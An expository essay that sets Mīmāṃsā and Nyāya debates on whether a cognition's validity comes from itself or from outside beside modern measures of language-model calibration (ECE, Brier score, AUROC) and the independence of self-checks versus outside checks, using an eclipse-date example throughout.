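# Self-certifying and externally checked belief in AI calibration and self-verification

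## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a program that continues text, and people now ask such programs questions of every kind. The problem is how far to rely on the answers. Researchers who study calibration measure whether the confidence attached to a model's answers matches how often those answers are right. Researchers who study self-verification measure how well a model can judge its own answers. Philosophers in classical India argued for about a thousand years over a more general version of the problem, namely whether a cognition counts as valid until something defeats it or only once something else has confirmed it.

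A woman planning a journey asks a model when the next total solar eclipse will be visible from Luxor, Egypt. The model answers "2 August 2027". She asks how sure it is, and it writes "95%". She asks it to check, and it replies that the date is correct. All three replies come from the same program, and it is not obvious what the last two add to the first. The number is informative if most answers to which this model attaches 95% turn out to be right, but she cannot tell from the number whether they do. The confirmation might also be useful, since a second look can catch a slip. But the model consulted no almanac before confirming the date, and whatever would have led it to a wrong date could also lead it to confirm one. On another view, she needed neither the number nor the confirmation, because she could reasonably rely on the date from the start, until she met a reason to doubt it.

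### The classical question

Kumārila Bhaṭṭa defended something close to that view in the seventh century. He belonged to Mīmāṃsā, a school devoted to interpreting the Vedas, the ancient scriptures of Brahmanical religion. In a verse of his *Ślokavārttika*, he asked whether a cognition has its validity or invalidity from itself or from something else. Łucyszyna (2021), in *Sāṃkhya on the Validity (prāmāṇya) and Invalidity (aprāmāṇya) of Cognition*, traces the whole later debate to that verse. A cognition (jñāna) is a single mental event that presents something as being so, truly or falsely, such as seeing a jar or understanding a sentence. Its validity (prāmāṇya) consists in coming from a knowledge source (pramāṇa), a process such as perception, inference or testimony that yields true cognitions. The answer mattered to Kumārila because the Vedas tell anyone who desires heaven to perform certain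 sacrifices, and nobody can observe whether the sacrifices work. He still asked the question about cognitions in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Kumārila* points out that he saw an advantage in arguing it for the case of perception.

Validity and invalidity can each come from the cognition itself (svataḥ) or from outside it (parataḥ), so there are four possible positions. Łucyszyna explains them with the example of a traveller in a forest who sees a lake ahead. In a verse of his fourteenth-century survey of the schools, which Cowell translated as *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha* in 1882, Mādhava attributes each position to a school.

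| Validity | Invalidity | What the traveller holds about seeing the lake | Owner in Mādhava's verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| from itself | from itself | The seeing shows by itself whether it is valid or not | Sāṃkhya |
| from outside | from outside | Something further, such as a drink, must show that it is valid, and something further must show that it is not | Nyāya |
| from outside | from itself | It is invalid until something confirms it | the Buddhists |
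| from itself | from outside | It is valid, unless a nearer view reveals a glade or he learns that his eyes are diseased | Mīmāṃsā and Vedānta |

The last column is less trustworthy than the others. Łucyszyna read the surviving Sāṃkhya texts up to the fifteenth century and found that they support the Mīmāṃsā position. Several scholars Łucyszyna cites find no support in Buddhist texts for the position the verse attributes to the Buddhists. Kumārila may have filled in the grid without having a real opponent in mind for every position.

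Mīmāṃsā and Nyāya agree that invalidity comes from outside a cognition, but they disagree about validity. Mīmāṃsā holds that cognitions are valid by default (svataḥ prāmāṇya). A cognition gets its validity from itself and keeps it unless it meets a defeater, which is a later cognition that contradicts it or reveals a fault in its cause. Kumārila's main argument is that a demand for confirmation would never end. Nyāya holds that validity comes from outside (parataḥ prāmāṇya), so something other than the cognition has to establish it. One candidate is successful action (arthakriyā), which means getting the result that the cognition led one to expect, as the traveller does when he quenches his thirst at the lake.

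### Truth, entitlement and knowing that one knows

Three questions are easily confused, both in Sanskrit and in discussions of AI. The first is what makes the eclipse date true. The positions of the Sun and the Moon over Luxor on the day make it true, regardless of anyone's confidence. The second is whether the woman is entitled to accept the date, which depends on what she has to go on. The third is how she could come to know that the date is true. She might be entitled to accept a date that is in fact right and still have nothing that shows it is right.

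The stock Indian example shows how the three differ. Someone sees the glint of mother-of-pearl and takes it for silver. His cognition is false from the start, but if the thing looks like silver and nothing suggests otherwise, it is reasonable for him to reach for it, and he discovers his mistake only when he looks closer. Kumārila's commentators disagreed about what "validity" means in such a case. McCrea (2018), in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*, compares the three commentators whose works on the passage survive. Umbeka, around 700, and Pārthasārathimiśra, in the eleventh century, took validity to be the agreement of a cognition with its object, so the glimpse of silver was never valid. Sucaritamiśra, who wrote between them, took it to be a cognition's power to convince us that something is so, which made the glimpse valid until the closer look cancelled it.

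The three agree, however, that a reasonable person is entitled to accept a clear cognition as long as no specific ground against it has turned up. Their dispute over the word "validity" is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ in practice. The dispute is also a good reason to check which of the three questions an argument is meant to answer before reading "validity" as simply truth or simply warrant.

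The schools disagree more sharply about knowing that one knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, Nyāya philosophers denied that knowing something is enough to know that one knows it. That takes a second cognition about the first. Yet they too treated cognitions as sound by default in everyday life and held that checking is needed only sometimes. A follower of Nyāya and a follower of Mīmāṃsā could therefore agree that the woman may rely on the date to book her journey, but disagree about what it would take for her to know that the date is right.

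### What a model's answer and its confidence are

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system then picks one token at random, weighted by those estimates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Who directed Fight Club?" as an example. The system may first pick "David" and then, with "David" now part of the text, "Fincher".

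The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "David" had a probability of 0.9 and "Fincher" after it had 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.855. This product shrinks quickly with length, even when each token is likely. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. For the fifty-token answer, this gives 0.8.

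The figure still measures only how likely one string of tokens is to follow the question, and a model may split its probability among "David Fincher", "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher", which are the same answer. Keeling and Street describe three ways researchers try to measure confidence in the claim itself. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can ask the question many times and count the answers, so that "Fincher" in 95 of 100 tries gives 95%. Or they can present the claim, ask "True or false?", and read off the probability of "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses this last method to score a model's check on its own answer. It divides the total probability of "True" in its various spellings by the total for "True" and "False" together.

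Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They also count hedging and refusing to answer as signals of confidence, because people read them that way. Chat users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities.

Researchers have not settled whether any degree of belief underlies the numbers. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive, and they add that the three methods might fail to track these states even if they exist. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's degree of belief as a hidden quantity. Nobody can read it off the weights, the numbers set by training, so every confidence score is an estimate made from output. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior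 in Language Models*, leave the nature of belief aside and ask whether one number, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, predicts its other responses to that case. For highly capable models it predicts them well, which is enough to make "belief" a useful shorthand. Here, a model's "belief" means an answer that it asserts, with no claim about an inner life.

### Calibration and discrimination

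Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. Measuring either requires only a confidence p between 0 and 1 for each answer and a verdict y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

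Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the answers into bins of similar confidence. It takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score has no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and verdict:

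Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Now suppose that a model gives ten answers, of which seven are right, and attaches 70% to every one. All ten fall in one bin, where average confidence is 0.7 and the share of right answers is 0.7, so the ECE is 0 and the model is perfectly calibrated. But each of the 21 ways of pairing a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence is no help at all in finding the three mistakes. As for the Brier score, each right answer contributes 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, which averages to 0.21. Other ways of attaching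 confidence to the same ten answers give quite different results (each distinct confidence level has its own bin):

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% to all ten | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 90% to the seven right, 80% to the three wrong | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 100% to five right ones, 40% to the other five | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

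The model that answers with 90% and 80% has the worst calibration in the table, but anyone who knew its record could discard every answer given at 80% and be left with no mistakes. Its calibration can also be corrected. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, so stretching or shifting the scale to fit the record loses no discrimination. Rescaling can't help separate right answers from wrong ones if a model gives 70% for everything. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone because a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence looks well calibrated.

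The Brier score is less likely to mislead because it depends on both discrimination and calibration, and it correctly ranks the last row of the table well ahead. But it does not show which property is missing. The scores of 0.21 and 0.20 are nearly equal, though the first comes entirely from a lack of discrimination and the second entirely from bad calibration.

Researchers differ over which measure matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is so often on the wrong scale. The choice seems to depend on who is using the number. A developer with a stock of checked answers can correct the scale and should care most about discrimination. The woman with the eclipse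 date has only one answer and one number, so she needs "95%" to mean a 95% chance that the answer is correct.

Even then it would describe a batch of answers without showing whether hers is one of the mistakes. Classical validity is more demanding and applies to single cognitions. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the classical schools, a genuine knowledge source never produces a false cognition, so a merely reliable process does not qualify. A perfectly calibrated model that is right seven times in ten would not be a knowledge source in this sense.

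### From self-checks to events

The woman could have the date checked in many ways, and they differ in independence, the degree to which the errors of a check are unrelated to the errors of what it checks. From least to most independent, the range runs roughly as follows:

1. the same model in the same conversation, with its own answer in front of it;
2. the same model in a fresh conversation, which contains the question and the date but no sign of where the date came from;
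3. another model;
4. a person, such as an astronomer;
5. a mechanical checker, here a program that computes the paths of the Sun and the Moon;
6. an event in the world: on the day, the sky over Luxor goes dark or it does not.

In a self-check, a model judges its own answer without new information, either in the same conversation or in a new one. An outside check draws on something other than that model. If the woman pastes a page from an almanac into the conversation and asks again, she has moved from a self-check to an outside check, even though the same model reads the page.

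A model's check of its own answer may turn out differently in the original conversation than in a fresh one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, so the belief it holds partway through a conversation may differ from the one it would form in a new conversation. Starting afresh removes the influence of the earlier text but not what the model absorbed in training. Phalod accordingly distinguishes slips in reasoning, which a self-check might catch, from systematic misconceptions, which the model may well repeat when it checks.

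Farther along the range, the order is only approximate. Another model may have learned a wrong date from the same web pages. An astronomer who has just read the model's answer is less independent than one who has not, and one who looks the date up is only as independent as the table she consults. An independent check can also be inaccurate. A coin toss is worthless as a check, even though its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. The program that computes eclipses may be nearly faultless, but it will still confirm the wrong thing if someone enters another city's coordinates.

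The eclipse itself avoids most of these problems, but it happens on 2 August 2027, long after the woman has to book. Someone must also see the sky go dark, and seeing is itself a cognition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, Kumārila could ask of any such test why his opponents accept the later cognition on its own account when they refused to accept the earlier one that way.

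## Validity by default: Kumārila's argument

Kumārila's question about the later cognition is part of the argument in verses 47 to 61 of the *Ślokavārttika*'s chapter on Vedic injunctions (codanā). He wrote in verse and left out steps, so readers have always had to rely on his commentators and the opponents who quoted him.

### The regress

In verse 47 Kumārila states that all knowledge sources have their validity from themselves. His reason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation, is that nothing else can produce a capacity that does not already exist by itself. His claim allows that cognitions have causes, since nobody sees a lake without eyes and light. *Examination of the Doctrine of Self-Sufficient Validity*, a chapter of an eighth-century Buddhist critique, contains a Mīmāṃsā gloss that explains that a knowledge source, once it exists, brings about its effect by itself.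 When the traveller in the forest has seen the lake, nothing more has to happen for the seeing to present a lake to him.

The critique is the work of Śāntarakṣita, who set out the Mīmāṃsā case at length in order to refute it. Kamlashila and Jha, in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, the one as commentator and the other as translator, give the argument more fully than Kumārila's verse does. It goes roughly like this:

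1. Suppose that seeing the lake is valid only if another cognition certifies it. The traveller might find that his eyes are healthy, or have a second cognition that agrees with the first.
2. The certifying cognition is also a cognition, so by the same rule it needs a certifier of its own.
3. That certifier needs another, and so on without end. If certification has to come first, nobody is ever entitled to accept anything. Kumārila's commentators said that the whole world would then be blind.
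4. The opponent can stop the series by letting some later cognition stand on its own. But then he has given up the rule, and he has no reason left for refusing the same treatment to the first cognition.

Kamalaśīla compares the opponent to a bird that flies out, sees no farther shore and has to return. The opponent may still reply that the later cognitions are better than the first. Mīmāṃsakas then ask what makes them better. The obvious answer is successful action, but Kumārila objects that finding one's thirst quenched is another cognition.

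The regress shows that anyone who accepts anything must accept some cognition without certification. It does not show that the first cognition should be accepted this way, let alone that every cognition should. To extend the conclusion to all cognitions, Kumārila must also claim that earlier and later cognitions do not differ in any relevant way. An opponent who can identify such a difference can agree that some cognition must be accepted without certification and still require certification for the first one.

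Łucyszyna separates two questions in the Indian debate, how validity is produced and how anyone ascertains it. The regress argument concerns only the second. McCrea reports that Pārthasārathimiśra made this point against his predecessor Umbeka (also spelled Uṃveka). Healthy eyes can be among the causes of seeing correctly without any regress, which begins only if the traveller must find out that his eyes are healthy before he may trust them.

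### Why invalidity comes from outside

Verse 53 states the positive doctrine that a cognition is valid simply because it is a cognition, and that only a defeater takes its validity away.

A defeater is also a cognition, so it has validity by default, just as the first cognition did. It can overturn the first cognition without being certified itself, so the regress ends after one step.

In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, Śāntarakṣita replies with a parody that inverts Kumārila's rule, in which cognitions are generally invalid and one escapes invalidity when nothing annuls it or when nobody has found its source defective. The parody does less damage than it seems to. If the mere absence of a defeater is enough to lift the invalidity, the inverted rule accepts the same cognitions as Kumārila's and differs only in wording. If someone must first establish that there is no defeater, the cognition that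 establishes this also starts out invalid, and the regress returns. Kumārila's asymmetry therefore has some support beyond his choice of words, since people can act on a rule that starts from acceptance but have nothing to begin with under one that starts from rejection and demands proof.

A different worry is that defeaters get special treatment, because the later of two conflicting cognitions is allowed to override the earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies on Kumārila's behalf that the later cognition does so only if it strikes the person as correcting the earlier one. A second glance that merely looked odd would not override the first. According to Kumārila, corrections typically arrive without effort, so a person need not look for them before believing what he sees.

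### The two kinds of defeater

When a traveller picks up what he took for silver and finds a shell, his second cognition directly contradicts his first. According to Keating, in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*, Kumārila holds in verse 57 that the falsity of the first cognition is part of the content of the second. Both cognitions are about the same thing, and the traveller needs no inference to get from "That is not silver" to rejecting "That is silver."

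The other kind of defeater reveals a fault in the cause. In his comment on verse 58, Pārthasārathi gives the example of a man who sees a shell as yellow and then learns that he has an eye disease. "I have an eye disease" does not contradict "That shell is yellow", because it is about his eyes, not the shell. It bears on the shell only once he concludes that the yellow comes from the disease, which is why Kumārila describes this kind of defeat as working by implication. Pārthasārathi adds that it is slower.

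The extra step matters because a faulty cause can still produce a true result. A man with diseased eyes may look at a shell that really is yellow. Once he learns that his eyes are diseased, he is no longer entitled to rely on the colour he sees, and he needs another way to find out the shell's colour. A direct contradiction is more informative, since he normally learns from it what the object is.

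### When to doubt and when to stop

In verse 60 Kumārila says that one should not suppose there is a defect if no cognition of a defect has arisen. In his commentary, which McCrea translates, Umbeka imagines an opponent who objects that later cognitions sometimes overturn even quite definite ones. The opponent concludes that we should always be suspicious, since a correction could still turn up at another time or in other conditions. Umbeka replies that a rational person does not doubt a clear cognition merely because some cognitions have gone wrong.

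Mīmāṃsā defines doubt fairly exactly. A man sees an upright shape in the distance that could be a post or a person. What he sees fits both, and he lacks the detail that would decide between them. Keating gives fog and smoke as another such pair. A cognition of this kind does not present anything as being so, and Kumārila excludes it from validity by default. A bare thought that one might be mistaken is different, because it supplies no second possibility with anything in its favour.

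This rule keeps doubt from spreading to everything, but Umbeka does not say how often a particular kind of cognition has to fail before its record becomes a reason for doubt. He says only that error "in some cases" is no reason to suspect the present one. A traveller who has been fooled by the same glint on the same beach on six of the last ten mornings surely has a specific ground for doubt, even if nothing has yet shown this morning's glint to be misleading.

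In verses 59 to 61, Kumārila explains that a defeated cognition is valid again if something defeats its defeater. Suppose a man sees a white shell on his table. The next day it looks yellow, and he decides he was wrong about its color. Then a doctor tells him he has developed an eye disease. This defeats the cognition of yellow, so the cognition of white is valid again. According to verse 61, one looks no further after three or four cognitions, and by then one of the competing cognitions has validity from itself.

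Taken as a strict limit, four cognitions would be arbitrary, since a fifth can overturn the fourth. McCrea takes the number as a rule of thumb about how soon such disputes usually settle. He also points to verses 75 and 76, where Kumārila attacks the idea that later agreement gives a cognition any additional validity. A cognition that survives four rounds is therefore acceptable in the same way and to the same degree as an unchallenged first glance. Kumārila can't say that it has earned more trust, as most people would, without admitting that tests add something, which would concede part of his opponents' case.

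The commentators finally appeal to common practice to answer whether anyone can claim knowledge if no stage is ever secure. Sucaritamiśra warned that unlimited doubt would end all worldly discourse. This is a good reason not to doubt everything, but it rests on what people need in order to live and talk together, and does not show that the beliefs they settle on are true.

### What the commentators took validity to be

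In a separate essay on the doctrine, Pārthasārathi sorted the disagreements among Kumārila's interpreters by three questions. The first is whether validity comes from the cognition itself or from the cognition's own causes, since the Sanskrit word svataḥ can mean "from itself" or "from its own". The second is whether validity really arises in this way or only appears to. The third is whether validity is agreement with the object or the power to convince.

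| Commentator | Where validity comes from | Arises or appears | What validity is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbeka | the cognition's own causes | arises | agreement with the object |
| Sucaritamiśra | the cognition itself | arises | the power to convince |
| Pārthasārathimiśra | the cognition itself | appears | agreement with the object |

Each reading has trouble with some part of the text. Umbeka makes good sense of the word "validity", since he can say that the glimpse of silver lacks it. But verse 53 describes validity as something a cognition has and then loses, and Pārthasārathi objected that a cognition cannot be true at first and false later. He proposes that the cognition loses the appearance of truth, so he has to read "validity" sometimes as real validity and sometimes as its appearance. Sucaritamiśra avoids this double meaning by reading validity as conviction, which a person can have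 and then lose.

Modern scholars are similarly divided. John Taber and Dan Arnold preferred Pārthasārathi and faulted Umbeka for indirectly requiring outside certification. They argued that if validity comes from good causes, a person must examine those causes to learn whether a cognition is valid. McCrea answers with Umbeka's own comments on verses 53 and 60, where Umbeka rejects any such examination. This seems a decisive defence of Umbeka on this point, although McCrea agrees that Umbeka's reading of svataḥ is strained. McCrea thinks that Sucaritamiśra came closest to Kumārila.

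The objection to Sucaritamiśra is that he has no good account of error. Bandurin (2025), in *Pārthasārathi Contra Sucarita*, uses the example of a patient who is convinced that he is Napoleon. Nothing shakes his conviction, so a view that reduces validity to conviction can hardly explain what is wrong with his belief. Other people are convinced that he is not Napoleon, but that only sets one conviction against another. To say that they are right and he is wrong, we need the idea that a belief can agree with how things are, which Sucaritamiśra, on McCrea's reading, has given up.

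Taber and Arnold also disagree with McCrea about what Pārthasārathi means when he ascribes validity to every cognition. They think he means warrant, which true and false cognitions both have. McCrea thinks he means truth, which every cognition appears to have. Sahota (2015), in *Generative knowledge*, reads Kumārila as prescribing a procedure for strengthening one's beliefs, whereas the classical commentators, as well as Taber and Arnold, read him as describing how cognitions strike us.

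Kei Kataoka, who edited and translated the chapter, thinks it cannot be read consistently, and Keating quotes his complaint of "theoretical disproportion and deflection". Bandurin traces part of the difficulty to Kumārila saying in one place that he is asking about every cognition and in another that he is asking about true ones. If Kataoka is right, the commentators were repairing the theory as much as explaining it. All three still endorse the rule about when to accept a cognition.

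### Does knowing bring knowledge that one knows?

In *Kumārila and knows-knows*, Immerman argues that validity by default, for Kumārila, means that anyone who acquires knowledge is thereby in a position to know that she has it, through the same source and with no further checks. For example, if a woman sees her cat on the couch, and the cat is there, she already has what she needs to settle whether she knows this. Being "in a position to know" requires little, so Ann, who has learned that her father has a sister, is in a position to know that she has an aunt, even if she doesn't know the word "aunt".

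Immerman mainly opposes the argument from independent checks, according to which the woman can know that her sight has given her knowledge only by using something else, such as an eye test. Since the optometrist might be a fraud, she could know where the cat is without being able to know that she knows. Immerman's Kumārila denies that she needs the eye test. To support this, Immerman describes a visitor who gets directions from a stranger in an unfamiliar city. If a friend asks whether he now knows the way, he would naturally say yes. It would be odd to reply that he can't tell whether he knows because he couldn't check whether the stranger was reliable. The observation is fair, but it only weakly supports the thesis, because the visitor would say the same if he were merely entitled to accept the directions and had never considered whether he knew that they gave him knowledge.

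Keating rejects this reading, at least for Kumārila as Pārthasārathi understood him. Part of his case is that a false cognition has the same default standing as a true one. If the woman has mistaken a lumpy pillow for the cat, her cognition is still warranted on the reading that Taber and Arnold favour, and still appears true on McCrea's. Neither property amounts to knowledge, so a standing that the mistaken cognition shares cannot be what puts her in a position to know that she knows.

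The rest of his case concerns how people become aware of their cognitions. Kumārila held that no cognition has itself as its object. Someone who sees a pot is aware of the pot, not his seeing of it, and the same is true when he later remembers the pot. He learns that he had a cognition of it only by reasoning that he could not remember it otherwise. Mīmāṃsā calls this reasoning postulation (arthāpatti), or positing something because a known fact would otherwise be impossible, and counts it as a source of knowledge separate from perception.

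On Keating's account, knowing that the cognition was valid also requires postulation. Pārthasārathi does not spell out the reasoning, but Keating suggests that it might start from the continued absence of defeaters, which would be hard to explain if the cognition were not valid. Repeated cognitions with the same content cannot replace this reasoning, because they have the same default standing as the first cognition and do not change the first one's standing.

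Under Kumārila's thesis, people may accept a cognition by default, but the cognition cannot confirm itself. The woman who believes that the cat is on the couch may go on believing it, but neither examining that belief nor having it again will help her know that she knows it.

Das (2022) offers another reading of the school than Keating's. *Knowledge and Independent Checks in Mīmāṃsā* holds that Kumārila's followers rejected the requirement of an independent check, and had a good argument for doing so, based on the connection between knowledge and action. As Bandurin summarises it, a person can rationally act on an appearance only if she already takes it to be knowledge, so acting to find out whether it is knowledge would presuppose the answer. The premise about rational action is open to question, since a thirsty man may sensibly walk toward what he thinks is only probably a lake.

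Das and Keating may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Das asks whether a person needs independent evidence before she can reasonably believe that she knows something, while Keating asks how she comes to know that she knows it. She could reasonably believe she knows where the cat is without having her eyes tested, and still need a separate piece of reasoning to know that she knows. Das and Keating differ over whether Kumārila's school would have accepted the argument from independent checks. But even if Immerman is right about that, his principle applies only to people who already have knowledge. The woman looking at the pillow has none, and as long as the pillow looks like a cat to her, the principle cannot help her find out whether she is seeing a cat or a pillow.

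### Vedic injunctions

Kumārila needed the argument to defend sentences such as the Vedic injunction that anyone who desires heaven should perform the agnihotra ritual. His opponents did not accept the Veda as a source of knowledge. Pārthasārathi saw that the thesis therefore had to cover every cognition, because limiting it to accepted sources of knowledge would have excluded the Veda. Śabara, whose commentary Kumārila was expanding, had already argued that a hearer who understands the injunction may call it false only if he knows of someone who performed the ritual and did not reach heaven.

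Kumārila applies the two kinds of defeater to this case in verses 62 to 110. Ordinary testimony can fail in either way. If a stranger says that the road to the right leads to the river, the listener may find a cliff there, or learn that the stranger is a liar or has never been to the district. Neither can happen with the Veda. Its injunctions concern future results that nobody can observe, so no observation contradicts them. And Mīmāṃsā holds that the Veda has no author, so there is no speaker who could be ignorant or dishonest. In his commentary on the law book of Manu, *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*, Medhātithi makes both points and concludes that the Veda's authority on duty is as evident as that of perception.

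The reasoning follows from the rule, but the rule offers much less support here than in the case of the lake. As the traveller walks toward the water, he could discover at any step that it is a glade. If he does not, that is some reason to think the lake is real, whatever Kumārila says about added validity. A person who performs the agnihotra would meet no defeater even if the ritual had no effect at all. The absence of one is therefore no evidence that the injunction is true, yet the rule treats the two absences alike. Keating's suggested route to knowing that one knows fails here for the same reason, since a lack of defeaters is not puzzling where none could have appeared.

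Untestability also doesn't favour the Veda over its rivals. Anyone could invent an injunction that promises heaven for some other ritual, and no observation would contradict it either. Only the claim that the Veda has no author distinguishes it from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that this claim is logically independent of the theory of validity. It rests on a separate doctrine that language and the Vedic texts are eternal.

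Even if one grants that doctrine, the lack of an author removes any speaker whose knowledge and honesty could support the testimony, along with any whose faults could undermine it. Someone who thinks that testimony needs a trustworthy source therefore has no reason to trust the text, and the missing author is an advantage only to those who already accept validity by default.

The default also gives a belief less protection than it seems to once someone argues against it. Keating reconstructs an exchange in which a Buddhist offers an inference that the Mīmāṃsā follower does not know the injunction to be true. The follower now has reasons on both sides, which is how Kumārila himself describes doubt, and by verse 145 a cognition in doubt has no validity. He cannot answer by repeating the injunction, so he has to argue from other premises that the Veda has no author and that its subject lies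 beyond observation.

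## Validity from outside: the Nyāya and Buddhist answers

Nyāya philosophers also wanted to defend the Veda, but they thought validity by default was a poor defense. The ninth-century philosopher Jayanta Bhaṭṭa held that the ultimate purpose of his school's teaching was to establish the Veda's authority. According to Kataoka's *A Critical Edition of the Prāmāṇya Section of Bhaṭṭa Jayanta's Nyāyamañjarī* (2016), he considered the Mīmāṃsā doctrine too weak to protect that authority. Jayanta argued that the Veda is valid because it does have an author, a God who perceives duty directly. To support this, he needed a general theory in which cognitions get their validity from outside, and he developed it mainly through everyday examples such as seeing water.

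### Trusting a cognition and certifying it

*Systematizing Nyāya* (Dasti, 2013) describes two levels of knowledge in Nyāya, following the philosopher Stephen Phillips's reconstruction. At the lower level, a traveller who sees a lake with healthy eyes in good light knows that there is a lake, even if he hasn't thought about his eyes or the light. He moves to the higher level only if he starts to doubt what he sees or a companion challenges him. He then looks for reasons to think his cognition came from a genuine knowledge source, and if he finds them, he knows that he knows.

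The second level involves apperception (anuvyavasāya), a cognition whose object is another cognition, as when the traveller notices that he is seeing a lake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya*, apperception is almost never wrong about what a cognition presents, but the cognition itself can still be wrong. For example, a woman whose glasses distort colours may take a purple truck for a red one, and she is still correct that she sees it as red. Noticing a cognition is therefore not enough to certify it, and the traveller usually needs an inference too.

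### Merits, flaws and a drink of water

One way to certify a cognition is to identify its source. An illusion can seem just like perception to the person who has it, so he needs signs to tell them apart. Nyāya calls the signs of a genuine source merits (guṇa) and the signs of an imitation flaws (doṣa). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) describes how they work for Gaṅgeśa, the fourteenth-century philosopher whose *Jewel* became the school's central text. With testimony, one asks whether the speaker knows the truth and wants to pass it on faithfully. With inference, one asks whether the general connection behind it holds, and the standard fallacies count as flaws. With sight, distance can be a flaw, since a friend may be too far away to recognise.

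Gaṅgeśa accepted that the Mīmāṃsā account is practically right in some cases, but denied that it is right in general. For example, someone holding a small āmalaka fruit in his palm hardly needs a second cognition to know that he sees it.

Kumārila's followers doubted that anyone could find merits, such as sound eyes, in the first place. Shah's *Indian Logic Part 02* summarises the debate as Jayanta presents it. If the traveller infers that his eyes are sound from their having shown him the lake correctly, he must already have settled that they did, so the inference is useless. This is a good objection if the present sight of the lake is his only evidence about his eyes. But he may have learned that they are sound from a doctor, or from the many other things he has seen and then touched.

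The other way to certify a cognition is by success in action. Gaṅgeśa imagines a man who saw water, went to it and is now drinking. The man's reasoning fits the five steps that Nyāya uses for formal arguments:

1. Thesis: my cognition of water was knowledge.
2. Reason: it led me to the water that I am now drinking.
3. Rule with an example: a cognition of water that is not knowledge does not lead to a drink, as when someone walks toward a mirage.
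4. Application: my cognition did lead to a drink.
5. Conclusion: it was knowledge.

In modern terms, the argument is that if the cognition had not been knowledge, he would not be drinking, but he is drinking, so the cognition was knowledge. This reasoning is valid, so whether it proves its conclusion depends on the rule in the third step.

That rule has exceptions. Suppose that shimmering air deceives the traveller, but when he reaches the spot he happens to find a spring behind a dune. He gets his drink, but for Gaṅgeśa his cognition was not knowledge, because knowledge requires the right kind of origin as well as truth. The drink is strong evidence that there was water, but weaker evidence that he had seen it. He can strengthen that evidence by, for example, checking whether the spring was visible from where he had stood. Vātsyāyana wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the school's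 founding text around the fifth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made the more modest claim that cognitions which guide us to success are likely to be true, and he treated success as a test of truth rather than its definition.

Another question is how the man knows the rule. Gaṅgeśa conceded that even hundreds of observations cannot exclude a counterexample. Iron scratches many earthen things, for example, but not diamond, which was also classed as earthen. He replied with his predecessor Udayana's principle that doubt must stop where it would contradict the doubter's own behaviour. A man who regularly lights a fire whenever he wants smoke cannot also doubt that fire causes smoke. His behaviour shows that he relies on the rule, but not that the rule is true, and he might rely on it while thinking it only very probable. Gaṅgeśa could accept this, because he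 did not think that knowledge requires freedom from every possible doubt.

### The argument from doubt

Gaṅgeśa's main argument against Mīmāṃsā rests on the fact that people sometimes doubt valid perceptions. A man in a desert might see real water, in good light and with good eyes, and wonder whether it is a mirage. If the validity of his perception had been evident in the perception itself, he would have known it was valid and could not have doubted it. He does doubt it, so the perception did not make its own validity evident.

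The argument works well against the Prābhākaras, who were Gaṅgeśa's main target according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They followed a pupil of Kumārila who had broken with his teacher, and they held that whatever causes a true cognition also causes knowledge that it is true. On that view, it is hard to explain how the man in the desert can be in any doubt.

A follower of Kumārila has more replies available. Kumārila excluded doubtful cognitions from validity by default, so if the man wavers between water and mirage from the start, his case falls outside the thesis. If he first sees water and only later remembers the mirages of the day before, the memory is a new ground for doubt. His later doubt does not show that he lacked anything earlier, because people can lose knowledge when they meet misleading evidence. Kamlashila and Jha also preserve a Mīmāṃsā comparison with the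 eye, which shows us things without our being aware of it. In the same way, a cognition can make its object known, and be valid, before anyone is aware of the cognition. Someone who holds this can accept Gaṅgeśa's conclusion and still say that the man was entitled to go and drink.

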